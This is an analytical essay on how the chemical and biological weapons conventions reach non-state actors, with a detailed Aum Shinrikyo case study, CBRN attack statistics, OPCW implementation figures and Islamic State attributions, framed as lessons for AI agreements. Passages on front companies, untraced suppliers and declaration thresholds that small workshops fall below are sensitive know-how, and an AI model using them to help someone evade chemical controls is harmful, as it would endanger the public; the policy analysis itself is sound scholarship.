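# Can International AI Agreements Constrain Non-State Actors? Evidence from the Chemical and Biological Weapons Regimes

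## How a treaty between states can reach private persons

Arms control treaties are agreements between governments. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, each ban an entire class of weapon. Governments wrote them mainly to address one another's arsenals, but private persons have made and used such weapons too. Most notoriously, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground in 1995. Proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence face the same difficulty, because some of the people governments fear would never sign one. The chemical and biological regimes, meaning the two treaties and the national laws, agencies and export rules around them, offer several decades of experience with this problem.

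### The two conventions

The CWC prohibits its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they hold. A standing body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checks compliance through declarations and inspections. Much of that checking is based on the treaty's "schedules", lists of chemicals which determine what a factory must report.

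The BWC is older and less elaborate. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, and 189 states have joined it, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Its fifteen articles set up no inspectorate. A member that suspects a breach can consult other members or ask the UN Security Council to investigate.

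Both treaties define what they prohibit by its purpose. Under this rule, the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical or biological agent is prohibited unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose, whether or not it appears on a list. Chlorine at a waterworks is lawful, but it becomes a chemical weapon if its owner intends to gas people with it. Lists alone could not keep up with new chemicals. *Rigid Structures, Evolving Threat*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of new chemical substances since the CWC schedules were created at more than 100 million, with about 15,000 more each day. But a customs officer can identify and weigh a substance without being able to tell what the buyer intends to do with it. The criterion is therefore more useful to prosecutors than to licensing offices, and in practice the regimes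 need lists as well.

### Why the obligation stops at the state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the general law of treaties, defines a treaty, for its purposes, as a written agreement "concluded between States", and a party as a state that has consented to be bound. Every treaty in force binds its parties, which must perform it in good faith. A terrorist group is not a party to the CWC, so it cannot breach it. A treaty normally covers the whole of a party's territory, and a party cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to perform. A government that has promised to stop private persons from making a weapon is therefore in breach if its statutes leave a gap.

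In some countries, courts can apply certain treaties as soon as the state ratifies them. Lawyers call such treaties self-executing, and the CWC is not one. In a 1998 note, *Compliance with Article VII*, the OPCW's Director-General reminded members of this and of their duty to give the convention effect in their own law. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Bond v. United States*, likewise held that the convention creates obligations only for the states that have joined it.

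In that case, the CWC's reach over a private person depended on how the Supreme Court read the American statute that implements the treaty. Carol Anne Bond had used toxic chemicals to assault another person, and federal prosecutors won a conviction under the statute. The Court unanimously reversed it in June 2014. Bettauer (2014) explains in *Supreme Court Limits Holding in Bond, Not Reaching Constitutional Treaty Implementation Authority* that six justices accepted that the statute's wording covered what Bond had done, but treated it as a purely local crime of the kind that individual American states normally prosecute.

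Customary international law, however, can bind people without a treaty. It consists of rules that states have long acted on and accept as law. *Chemical Weapons and Non-State Actors*, a legal review of treaties, UN resolutions and state practice, concludes that custom now prohibits any use of chemical weapons by a non-state actor. That helps in condemning an armed group and perhaps in trying its leaders later, but it helps less with prevention, because the conclusion is about use and police want to act while someone is still buying equipment. A customary ban may also be of little use to a prosecutor without a statute. The review cites a 1999 Australian ruling that nobody could stand trial for genocide in Australia without domestic legislation, even though genocide is a crime under international law.

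### Four routes to a private person

A treaty can reach private persons most directly through criminal law. Both conventions require member states to prohibit private persons from doing what the treaty prohibits states from doing, and the CWC expressly requires penal legislation. UNODA's *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention* notes that the necessary measures depend on each country's circumstances and legal system, so two states can both comply with quite different statutes. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999) points out that enforcing criminal law can encroach on freedom of speech, religion and organisation.

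A state can also control materials and equipment by making owners account for them and lock them up, and by requiring a licence to produce, sell or export them. These controls can work even if an attacker does not fear prison, provided he needs something that is scarce, recognisable and in somebody else's hands. One reason to expect that need, according to Zanders, is that a state can buy technology abroad and hire specialists for a limited job, while a terrorist group works in secret and has to win a specialist over to its cause before it can use him. Each time the group tries to buy something or approaches an outsider, someone may refuse or call the police.

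The OPCW explains that CWC verification covers private chemical companies as well as government facilities. A company has to admit inspectors because its government has promised that it will. Routine inspectors visit only declared sites, where they can find discrepancies. Finding a secret workshop is a matter for the police and intelligence services.

Of the ways a treaty can reach private persons, only a ban on state help directly binds the actor whose conduct is at issue, which is the state. Members of the BWC undertake not to assist, encourage or induce anyone, including private groups, to acquire biological weapons. States are the obvious source of such help. Zanders writes that after the Second World War governments owned or controlled the facilities where the last stages of weapons production took place, which kept those technologies out of most people's reach. A government that breaks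 its BWC undertaking can give a private group, in one transfer, what the group could not have built in years.

### Malicious groups and law-abiding companies

The UN Security Council, in *Resolution 1540* (2004), defined a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in activities within the resolution's scope. This definition covers a terrorist cell and, read literally, a chemical manufacturer trading on its own account, but the two have very little in common for purposes of control. The manufacturer has an address, a licence to lose and managers who want to avoid prison, so it will usually file its declarations and admit inspectors as the law requires. People who plan a massacre do not file declarations, and many have already accepted the risk of prison or death.

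Governments also cannot count on shared norms to restrain malicious groups. Zanders argues that the norm against these weapons developed among sovereign states that regarded each other as equals, and that a sect which sees outsiders as damned may never have shared it. CSIS similarly finds that actors outside the CWC, including the Islamic State, face little normative restraint. A reporting duty can therefore work very well on the chemical industry but affect a malicious group only indirectly, because the group would have to buy from that industry.

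People who misuse dangerous materials can have lawful access to them. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes a criminal organisation in Hawaii that released a toxic fumigant in nightclubs on five occasions between 2015 and 2017. The organisation included a termite-control company, which gave it lawful access to dangerous chemicals. Binder also finds that the few sophisticated attempts with biological agents were crimes involving insiders. Border checks and bans on sales to strangers would not stop an employee who already has access. Vetting staff and auditing stocks might, and a state can place those duties only on the employer.

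### Counting the attacks

Deterred attackers leave no record, so it is hard to judge whether any of this works. Researchers can, however, count plots and attacks. The best-known effort is by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. The database behind its *Violent Non-State Actor Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN) Data Portal* covers ideologically motivated events, from abandoned plots to completed attacks.

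Binder reports 593 events from 1990 to 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Chemical agents were involved in 83.5 per cent of the 284, and biological agents in only 28 cases. Every biological attack or attempt in the data since 2011 has involved a toxin, a poison produced by a living organism, rather than an infectious agent. The known death toll is 546, with at least 5,845 people injured. Worldwide, this averages about eight attacks or attempts and sixteen deaths a year. The number of events has generally fallen since about 2000, with interruptions, the longest during the Islamic State's campaign of 2014 to 2017.

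These figures deserve some caution. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier version of the same database and counted 980 deaths over a shorter period, 1990 to 2020. Binder counts only people known to have died from the agents themselves, which probably accounts for much of the gap. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* used a separate source, the Global Terrorism Database, and found 44 deaths in 353 chemical incidents. That total includes seven deaths from the Tokyo attack, for which Zanders gives thirteen. All these counts rest on public reports, so they cover countries with open courts and an active press better than others.

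Purely criminal cases are another gap. Binder's team has begun a separate list of them, mostly from 2014 to 2023, and its 71 events already include at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. The exact toll is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that incidents are rare and have recently declined. The Global Terrorism Database also shows the decline, from 32 chemical incidents in 2016 to between three and five a year in 2020 and 2021.

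### Why are they rare?

One explanation is law and controls. Another is that the weapons are hard to make and use, and a third is that few violent people want them.

If law and controls are responsible, plots should fail at the point where the state or a supplier intervenes, through a refused sale, a tip to the police or an arrest. Attacks should also be more common where no government can enforce its laws, and they should decline after a country tightens its rules while bombings and shootings continue as before. Some of the data fit these predictions. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place amid an active insurgency, and Binder finds that changes in the number of foiled and abandoned plots seem to track stronger enforcement. But insurgents often have money and a stable base, and they are fighting a war, so attacks would also cluster there if skill or motive were the deciding factor. Stronger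 enforcement can also raise the number of recorded plots, because police who look harder will find more of them.

If technical difficulty is the obstacle, there should be groups with ample money, firm intent and little interference that still produced poor weapons, or none. This is the core of Zanders's case. He describes a weapons programme as a series of thresholds, such as finding skilled people, choosing an agent or building a means of dispersal. Crossing each one takes money or time, or makes the programme harder to keep secret. The programme fails if these burdens add up to more than the group can bear, and if the group can only just bear them, the weapon falls well short of the plan. Binder's finding that violent non-state actors generally lack significant chemical or biological skills fits this account, although the data don't include educational background for most of the people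 covered.

However, difficulty seems to explain the absence of huge death tolls better than the absence of attacks. Binder's records include twelve individuals whose plots killed at least five people each, for a total of 203 deaths. Only one was known to have an advanced education, and all twelve were criminals without an ideological cause. This suggests that a determined person with ordinary training can kill several people with a toxic substance, and that ideological attackers mostly choose not to.

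The remaining explanation is motive. Evidence for it would be groups that had the means and never tried, or that dropped the idea before meeting any obstacle. Zanders writes that terrorist organisations have on the whole shown relatively little interest in chemical and biological materials. He thinks this is partly because the weapons do not fit their goals. Armies selected their agents to suit military missions, and these agents have no obvious advantage for an assassin or saboteur. In Binder's data, 12 of the 32 plots that the plotters themselves abandoned led to a plot with conventional weapons. This could mean that the plotters preferred bombs, or that they could not get or make the chemicals. In 2017 a cell in Sydney gave up a chemical plan, tried to bomb an aircraft instead, failed, and returned to a chemical plan before the authorities stopped it. This hardly suggests a lack of interest.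 Motives can also change. CSIS warns that analysts have underrated chemical weapons by judging them on lethality and neglecting their power to terrorise.

The explanations overlap, which makes them even harder to test. A licensing rule that keeps an ingredient off the open market makes a chemical or biological plot technically harder, and therefore less attractive than a bombing. Counting attacks cannot separate these effects. Cases in which one factor varied while the others stayed roughly fixed are more informative, such as a rich and motivated group under weak controls or a trained insider with lawful access. The treaties are a promising model to copy if controls kept the number of attacks down, but if technical difficulty did, the protection will last only while such attacks remain difficult.

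### Where AI comes in

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Governments worry that such a model could give a private person the expert help that violent groups have mostly lacked, with weapons or with other crimes such as cyberattacks. When a company runs the model on its own servers, it can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that make it work, and run it themselves, and the developer cannot recall the copies. An early warning came from specialised chemistry software rather than a frontier model. Tin and colleagues cite an experiment in which such a system took less than six hours to propose new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than known warfare agents. These predictions were far from a weapon, but a new molecule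 would not be on any control list. The general purpose criterion would still make it illegal to produce one as a weapon, though enforcement would depend on someone discovering it.

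## Aum Shinrikyo: a private weapons programme in Japan

Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and several years in which the Japanese authorities mostly left it alone. It tried to make biological and chemical weapons. The biological ones failed completely, and the chemical ones killed people in three cities, though far fewer than the leaders had hoped.

Most of what outsiders know about the programme's inner workings comes from interviews. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which was published as *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011). A corrected second edition also appeared in Japanese as *オウム真理教* (2012). The team held 25 interviews with six former members between April 2008 and May 2012, and followed up many of them by letter. Twenty of the interviews were with two men on death row: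 the chemist Masami Tsuchiya and the leader's doctor, Tomomasa Nakagawa. Prison interviews lasted an hour at most and could not be recorded. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, refused to talk, so the account of his failures relies on the memories of colleagues, one of whom had been his rival.

### Money, recruits and front companies

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, founded Aum Shinrikyo as a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984. It had about 4,000 members by the end of 1989. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, writes that by 1995 the group had about 10,000 members in Japan and some two dozen properties. Members who took vows cut ties with their families and gave the group everything they owned, which according to Zanders could include companies. Followers also paid thousands of dollars for a single initiation ritual.

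In August 1989 the Tokyo government recognised Aum as a religious corporation. It had at first refused because parents were complaining about minors who had joined, but members besieged officials with protests and threatened to sue the governor. Recognition brought tax exemptions and legal protection against state interference. Zanders adds that Japanese authorities generally kept their distance from religious bodies in reaction to the persecutions before 1945.

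Many recruits came from universities where Asahara had lectured. Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry, and Endo had done graduate research on viruses at Kyoto University. Hideo Murai, a physicist who had worked in a steel company's research department, later directed the weapons projects. The leaders did much of their buying through companies. One front company bought rural land for them in 1990. In 1993, when they wanted chemicals and equipment in bulk, they set up two more under a nominal chemical firm that the group already owned, so suppliers would have seen orders from a chemical business.

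By then members had committed several murders. In February 1989 they strangled a follower who wanted to leave. In November they killed Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for members' families, and his wife and one-year-old son. An Aum badge lay at the scene, but police did not visit the group until sixteen days later, after Asahara had left for Germany. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, traced the group's crimes back almost to the date of its legal recognition.

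### The biological programme

Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament in February 1990. The campaign cost about $7 million, and he won 1,783 of roughly 500,000 votes. The defeat hardened his view that the public was not worth saving, and he ordered his senior followers to obtain botulinum toxin, a nerve poison that certain bacteria produce. Between March and July the group made hundreds of tonnes of liquid and sprayed it from trucks 20 to 40 times. The targets included two US naval bases, Narita airport and the parliament building. The authorities noticed nothing, and nobody fell ill, not even a member who slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned.

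In 1993 Endo tried anthrax, using an animal vaccine strain that does not cause the disease. Two former leaders told Danzig's team that the people involved knew this but believed Endo had made the strain dangerous by genetic engineering. Genetic analysis of a surviving sample indicates that he had not.

Endo might have obtained a dangerous strain from a culture collection, an institution that stores microbes and supplies them to researchers. Nakagawa said the group discussed ordering from one in the United States but dropped the idea because its records might lead investigators back to them. No collection had refused them a strain, but they turned instead to a sympathiser with access to the bacterium.

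Police interrupted the programme twice without knowing that it existed. In October 1990 they arrested three leaders for fraud over the purchase of the rural land. The group was building a chemical plant there, and its leaders, expecting a raid, dismantled it and removed every trace of weapons work. In the summer of 1993 people living near an Aum building in Tokyo complained of a foul smell during an anthrax release. Police took samples, and the group moved the work to its compound at Kamikuishiki, a village near Mount Fuji. Bleek writes that nobody tested the samples until after the subway attack.

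### Sarin and the Matsumoto attack

The chemical work went much faster. In June 1993 Murai asked Tsuchiya to study chemical agents, supposedly for the group's self-defence. Working from published literature, Tsuchiya made a small amount of sarin within about a month of setting up his equipment. Aum had many followers in Russia, but Danzig and colleagues found no evidence that Russians had supplied his method.

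Murai then ordered about 70 tonnes. The group built a factory at Kamikuishiki, where about 100 members worked. The UN estimated that the factory and its contents cost $30 million. The first edition of the interview study reported that the factory had produced a small amount of sarin, but the second edition withdrew that finding and concluded that all the sarin the group used had come from laboratories. The group tried twice in late 1993 to kill the leader of a rival religious movement. Both attempts failed, and one of the attackers nearly died of poisoning in the second.

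On 27 June 1994, Aum members drove a truck to Matsumoto, a city in central Japan, and released sarin near the lodgings of judges whom they expected to rule against the group in a lawsuit. A light wind carried the gas into neighbouring homes. The judges survived, but eight other people died. Police found weedkiller in one victim's home and focused their investigation on him.

Better leads followed from July, when residents near the Kamikuishiki compound complained of a strange smell. In September and October, lawyers who opposed the group told police in Kanagawa, the prefecture south of Tokyo, about drugs in its initiation rites and a lynching at one of its facilities. In November, after another leak, police took soil from just outside the factory and found residues that sarin and its manufacture leave behind. By the end of 1994, they had physical evidence of sarin at a known address, a few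 months after somebody had killed eight people with it. Newspapers reported the residues on 1 January 1995. The group's leaders, again expecting a raid, destroyed most of their stock and put a Buddhist statue at the factory's entrance.

### The Tokyo subway attack

A kidnapping finally led the police to plan a raid. On 28 February 1995, Aum members seized an official of a notary's office, hoping to learn where a relative of his who had fled the group was hiding. The official died in captivity the next day. A fingerprint linked a member to the crime, and police planned to search the group's premises on 22 March.

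The leaders found out, and on 18 March they planned an attack. On the morning of the 20th, five members punctured bags of sarin on trains on three lines that meet at Kasumigaseki, the station that serves police headquarters. The group had made this sarin in two days, and it was about half as potent as the sarin used in Matsumoto. Police pressure provoked the attack, but it had also led the leaders to destroy their purer stock in January. Danzig and colleagues conclude that more people would have died if the group had kept that stock.

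Sources disagree on the number of victims mainly because they count different things. *Other Violent Incidents*, from Japan's Ministry of Justice, gives 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured in Tokyo, counting as injured those who received payments under a relief law for Aum's victims. Danzig and colleagues cite the prosecution's October 1995 figures of 11 dead and 3,796 injured, which later rose to 13 and 6,252. The higher injury figure consists largely of people who sought compensation. Probably only hundreds of people had severe physical injuries. A blog post, *Silent Death March* (2025), gives 14 dead, which may include a later death among the injured.

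Japan's Ministry of Justice, relying on trial records, counts about 140 injured at Matsumoto, while Danzig and colleagues give 200. Zanders, writing in 1999, reported seven dead and 600 injured. Zanders's higher injury figure probably includes people with mild symptoms who were not included in the trial. The ministry also records one death from VX, another nerve agent, which Aum members used in December 1994 to murder a company employee in Osaka whom Asahara believed to be a spy.

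A court gave its judgment on Asahara in February 2004. Japan hanged him and six other members in July 2018, as The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* (2018) reports.

### What Japanese law prohibited before the attack

Japan had joined the BWC in 1982 and passed a law to implement it the same year, so Endo's programme was illegal from the start. The law did not lead to its discovery. The perpetrators were never prosecuted for their failed biological attacks (Sugishima, 2012, *Aum Shinrikyo and the Japanese Law on Bioterrorism*).

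Japan had signed but not ratified the CWC, however, and no Japanese statute prohibited making poison gas. According to Danzig and colleagues, this is why police who had evidence of sarin production still could not charge the group unless they could link it to a particular murder, assault or abduction.

That explanation is only partly convincing. The Ministry of Justice lists the sarin factory among the thirteen cases in which the courts convicted Asahara and dates the offence from November 1993 to late December 1994. Parliament passed the chemical weapons law more than three months later, so the conviction must rest on older law. Japan's Penal Code already punished preparation for murder, and the ministry describes the factory's purpose as the murder of an unspecified number of people. Prosecutors therefore had an offence to charge, but they had to prove what the owners intended, which soil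 samples alone could not do. A ban on making sarin would have removed that difficulty by making manufacture itself a crime.

The gap in the law on poison gas can explain hesitation between November 1994 and March 1995. It can't explain why police gave so little weight to the badge in the Sakamoto home, or why they overlooked a group with an obvious grudge against the judges in Matsumoto, since murder was already illegal in 1989. Danzig and colleagues blame these failures on a fragmented police force, the wide freedom that religious bodies enjoyed, and a general lack of concern about terrorism. These factors probably mattered more than the gap in the law.

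Parliament closed the gap quickly. According to *To support national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, Japan enacted its chemical weapons law on 5 April 1995, sixteen days after the subway attack, brought the controls on sarin and similar chemicals into force on 5 May, and ratified the CWC on 15 September. Japan had been enforcing parts of the convention for almost two years when the convention took effect in April 1997.

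Japan's *Act on Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and Control of Specific Chemicals* (1995, since amended) applies directly to individuals. Article 3 forbids "any person" to make, possess or transfer chemical weapons. It extends the ban to toxic chemicals and their ingredients if the purpose is to make such weapons, which writes the general purpose criterion into criminal law. The Act also requires a licence to make or use the most dangerous listed chemicals. A licensed manufacturer may supply them only to a licensed user, must keep them locked up, and must record how much it has made and who has received it. Anyone who moves them by road must first notify the local public safety commission.

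### Why the chemistry worked better than the biology

The interview study's central finding concerns the difference between explicit knowledge, which a person can get from books, and tacit knowledge, which comes only with practice and is hard to write down. Danzig and colleagues compare tacit knowledge to playing a sport or speaking a foreign language. A trained chemist like Tsuchiya could get most of what he needed for small-scale work by reading. Endo read too, but keeping bacteria alive, growing the right ones and preserving their harmful properties require practice, and he had trained with viruses. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said at the study's launch, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

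The biological programme fell further behind the chemical one because its results were harder to test. A chemist can measure a product's strength within an hour or so, but Endo's team could not tell whether the organism was harmless, had died in storage or had been destroyed by the sprayer. Endo kept blaming the sprayer. An outside specialist might have settled the question, but the leaders would not risk asking one, because secrecy protected the programme from the police. They gave the work to trusted insiders, whom they ranked largely by religious standing.

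Aum may have had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones because Tsuchiya was a gifted chemist and Endo a mediocre microbiologist. Danzig and colleagues accept that the difference in ability mattered, but they argue that biology would have been harder for any group in Aum's position. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of their research, thinks bungling contributed as much to the group's troubles as the inherent difficulty of the task. He also identifies so many separate obstacles that removing any one of them would probably not have produced a working weapon. Before the interviews, Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, had already argued that Aum's failure despite its wealth and motivation showed that mass-casualty biological attacks are considerably harder than many people assume.

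A lack of tacit knowledge also limited the chemical programme, but at a later stage. Moving from a laboratory to a factory takes experience in running large plants, and according to Nakagawa the men in charge simply tried to enlarge the laboratory process. Leaks and accidents followed, and the group shut the factory down in December 1994. Nakagawa believed the group could have solved these problems in a few more years. His estimate deserves some weight, because the group had kept returning to the work after each failure. Such a skill barrier gives the authorities time, but this helps only if they are watching for such programmes. A central dispute about open-weight models is whether AI models can now supply part of the missing skill.

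### If the CWC had been in force in 1993

Suppose the convention had taken effect in 1993, with Japan a full member and something like the 1995 Act in force. That year, Tsuchiya first made sarin and the front companies began buying in bulk.

The new criminal offence would have had the best chance of stopping the group. Police who found the residues in November 1994 could have sought a search warrant for illegal manufacture without first showing who had attacked Matsumoto or what the factory's owners intended. A search then would probably have found the stock and the laboratories four months before the subway attack. But police might not have investigated even with the new offence in place, since they left the 1993 samples untested when the biological weapons law had been in force for over a decade. The soil evidence also came after the Matsumoto attack, so a search based on it could not have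 prevented the deaths there.

Fear of punishment would have done little to deter the group. After the Sakamoto murders, an aide read the killers the relevant criminal law, which carried the death penalty, but most of them went on to commit further crimes. On 5 May 1995, the day the new controls took effect, members still at large tried to release cyanide gas in the Tokyo subway. Their device failed, but four people were hurt.

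It is harder to judge whether controls on purchases would have worked. Tsuchiya ordered his first equipment openly through an Aum company, and the group's avoidance of culture collections suggests that traceable sales worried its leaders. A licence application would have had to name the applicant, the chemical, its purpose and the place of use. Making seventy tonnes of sarin would also have required large orders over many months, with many chances for someone to ask questions. However, the Act requires licences only for the most dangerous chemicals. For others on its lists, including some with large civilian markets, it relies on notification by manufacturers, and the CWC sets its reporting thresholds for industrial quantities. A front company could have bought many ordinary materials as any other firm does. The laboratories that supplied the attacks also needed far less material than the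 factory. Purchase controls would most likely have hampered the factory, which never worked, although an inquiry into its orders could have led police to the rest of the programme.

International inspectors would almost certainly have missed the group, because Asahara would not have declared his sites. The CWC also lets one member demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another at short notice. But a foreign government would first have had to suspect the compound, and the Senate staff wrote that most people outside Japan had not heard of the group until after the subway attack. The Japanese police did not need foreign inspectors to search the group's buildings near Mount Fuji.

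The convention's duty to cooperate might have helped earlier than any of these measures. Ahmed (2025), in *Marking 30 Years since the Tokyo Subway Attack*, points out that the CWC's article on national implementation requires members to cooperate with one another as well as pass laws. In September 1993 Asahara and 24 followers flew to Australia, where police seized chemicals that customs officers had found in their luggage. Endo and Nakagawa were each fined 2,400 Australian dollars for taking dangerous goods onto an aircraft. The group bought replacements locally and travelled to a remote sheep station. Australian police later concluded that the group had tested nerve agent on sheep there, but Nakagawa dismissed this as rumour, and Danzig and colleagues could not settle the question. If Australia had reported the seizure to a Japanese office responsible for chemical weapons, that office would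 have had the names of the group's leader and its chief biologist nine months before Matsumoto. But the customs officers treated the chemicals as a danger to the aircraft, and a treaty would have changed that only if someone had taught them to suspect a weapon.

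## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Islamic State's chemical attacks

By 2015 the CWC had been in force for eighteen years, and both Iraq and Syria had joined it. That summer the Islamic State, a jihadist group that had seized large parts of the two countries, attacked a Syrian town with shells filled with sulfur mustard, a blistering agent first used in the First World War. Unlike Aum Shinrikyo's attack on Tokyo, which happened before Japan had a chemical weapons law, the Islamic State's attacks show how the treaty performs once it is in place. The conditions were unusually hard, though, because the group governed whole cities that no police force could search.

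### What Article VII requires

The treaty deals with private persons mainly in Article VII. The OPCW's Executive Council, a group of member states that oversees day-to-day compliance, restated the article's basic duties in its decision on non-state actors, *Addressing the Threat Posed by the Use of Chemical Weapons* (2017). Each State Party must prohibit people and companies on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, from doing what the treaty forbids the state to do, and it must attach criminal penalties. It must not permit such activity in any place under its control. It must also extend its criminal law to its nationals abroad, so that a citizen who helps make a chemical weapon in another country commits a crime at home. This last duty covers only individuals, and each state decides whether to pursue its companies for what they do overseas.

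Article VII distinguishes territory from control. A government that has lost a province to an armed group must still have a law that bans chemical weapons there, but it has to stop the banned activity only in places it controls. On a plain reading, a government can comply fully with Article VII while an armed group inside its borders makes poison gas.

Article VI adds a broader duty for each member to "adopt the necessary measures" to ensure that anyone who makes, holds, transfers or uses toxic chemicals on its territory does so only for permitted purposes. The duty covers every toxic chemical, whether or not the convention lists it, but governments choose the measures.

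### How the OPCW counts national laws

In 2013 the States Parties agreed on a minimum set of laws for a country that has neither chemical weapons nor chemical plants large enough to declare. The OPCW calls these laws the "initial measures" and scores every member against seven of them:

- definitions of the treaty's main terms, such as "chemical weapons" and "toxic chemicals"
- controls on toxic chemicals, with reports on imports and exports of those in the schedules
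- a ban on the activities that the treaty prohibits
- penalties for breaking the law
- application of the criminal law to nationals abroad
- a legal basis for issuing detailed regulations
- a National Authority, the office that deals with the OPCW and with other members

Countries with larger chemical industries need further laws, for example to make companies file declarations and admit inspectors.

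According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 166 of the 193 States Parties had reported some implementing legislation by 31 July 2025, with 130 covering all seven measures and 36 covering only some. The other 27 had either told the OPCW that they had no such law or sent it no information. In its annual note on terrorism the following March, the OPCW (2026) reported 131 States Parties with all seven measures, 36 with some and 26 with none on record. The Marshall Islands, which passed its law in September 2025, probably accounts for the change. Only 107 States Parties had covered all seven measures in 2013, so the number has grown by about two a year.

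Governments have found some of the measures much easier than others. Every government except Somalia's has named a National Authority, which a minister can do by letter. Only 132 had fully extended their criminal law to nationals abroad, one of the lowest figures for any measure the OPCW reports. Thousands of foreigners travelled to join the Islamic State, and their home countries could use this provision to prosecute any who worked on its chemical weapons.

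The figures come from the governments themselves, through a questionnaire that the OPCW sent to every member in 2025. It received 136 replies and generally kept the previous entry for the other members. Only nine of the 27 countries without reported legislation answered. Some governments reported less legislation than they had in earlier years, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping, and a number of them said they lacked a full overview of their own laws on the subject. The OPCW can check some of the answers, because 159 members have sent it the text of at least part of their legislation. But the score does not cover prosecutions, refused licences or the number of police officers who could recognise a chemical workshop, so a country can have all seven measures in law without the capacity to enforce any of them.

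New rules also take a long time to reach national law. In November 2019 the members added several nerve agents to the treaty's strictest list, after a Novichok attack in the English city of Salisbury the year before. The change bound every member from June 2020. Five years later it had taken effect in the law of 82 members, and another 12 were working on it. The other 99 had either done nothing or not told the OPCW what they had done. Part of the difference arises because some countries' statutes refer directly to the treaty's list and need no amendment when it changes, while others copy the list and must be amended.

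### Schedules, declarations and inspections

The schedules sort chemicals by how useful they are as weapons and how much civilian industry needs them. The treaty's Verification Annex sets the yearly amounts at which a plant must report its activity and at which inspectors may visit.

| Category | What it covers | A declaration is due above | Routine inspection is possible above |
|---|---|---|---|
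| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents and close relatives with little or no civilian use, such as sarin and sulfur mustard | Almost any production; a state may hold at most one tonne in total | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Ingredients and some toxic chemicals with limited commercial use | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk but that have also served as weapons or ingredients, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
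| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Most other carbon-based products of the chemical industry | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some compounds | 200 tonnes |

A company reports to its National Authority, which combines the reports into a national declaration and sends it to the OPCW in The Hague. According to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*, British sites enter their data in a secure online database, and in August and September 2025 the National Authority sent the OPCW the 2026 plans of sites in all three schedules. Inspectors then visit a selection of declared sites and compare what they find with the declarations. The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections for each of 2024 and 2025, down from its usual 241. It intended 130 of them for plants that make unscheduled chemicals.

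These thresholds make sense against an army. When governments negotiated the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons. A state that wanted a new arsenal would have needed industrial plants, and a diversion large enough to matter in a war would probably have shown up in a declared site's accounts. The thresholds also keep inspections manageable, because an inspectorate that makes about 200 visits a year could not cover every university laboratory and small paint factory in the world. Governments that want to inspect only large data centres would face the same trade-off.

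Much smaller quantities are enough for a murder or an act of terror. CSIS argues that most modern programmes, state or private, no longer need the large plants and bulk supplies of the past and can operate with the equipment of a research laboratory. A workshop this small falls below the thresholds for most chemicals. Making a Schedule 1 agent there is illegal at almost any quantity, but routine inspections cover only declared sites.

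Common industrial chemicals create a different gap. Chlorine is not on any of the schedules, and the rules for unscheduled organic chemicals do not cover it because it contains no carbon. The general purpose criterion still bans it as a weapon, but CSIS considers it too widespread to control.

### What investigators attributed to the Islamic State

Two international bodies were assigned to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The UN Security Council created the first, the joint UN-OPCW Joint Investigative Mechanism, in August 2015, and Russia blocked its renewal in November 2017. In June 2018, the OPCW's members voted to have the organisation identify perpetrators itself, and its Investigation and Identification Team started work a year later.

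The joint mechanism attributed two mustard attacks to the Islamic State, both in Aleppo province: one on the town of Marea on 21 August 2015 and one at Um-Housh on 16 September 2016. *Chemical Weapons and Non-State Actors* lists the four attacks it attributed to Syrian government forces: three with chlorine in 2014 and 2015, and the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017. The OPCW team has since reported on seven more incidents. It attributed one of them, a second attack on Marea on 1 September 2015, to the Islamic State and the other six to government forces. The latest of these findings, on a 2016 attack in Kafr Zeita that injured 35 people, came out in January 2026. Together the two bodies have attributed ten attacks in Syria to the government and three to the Islamic State.

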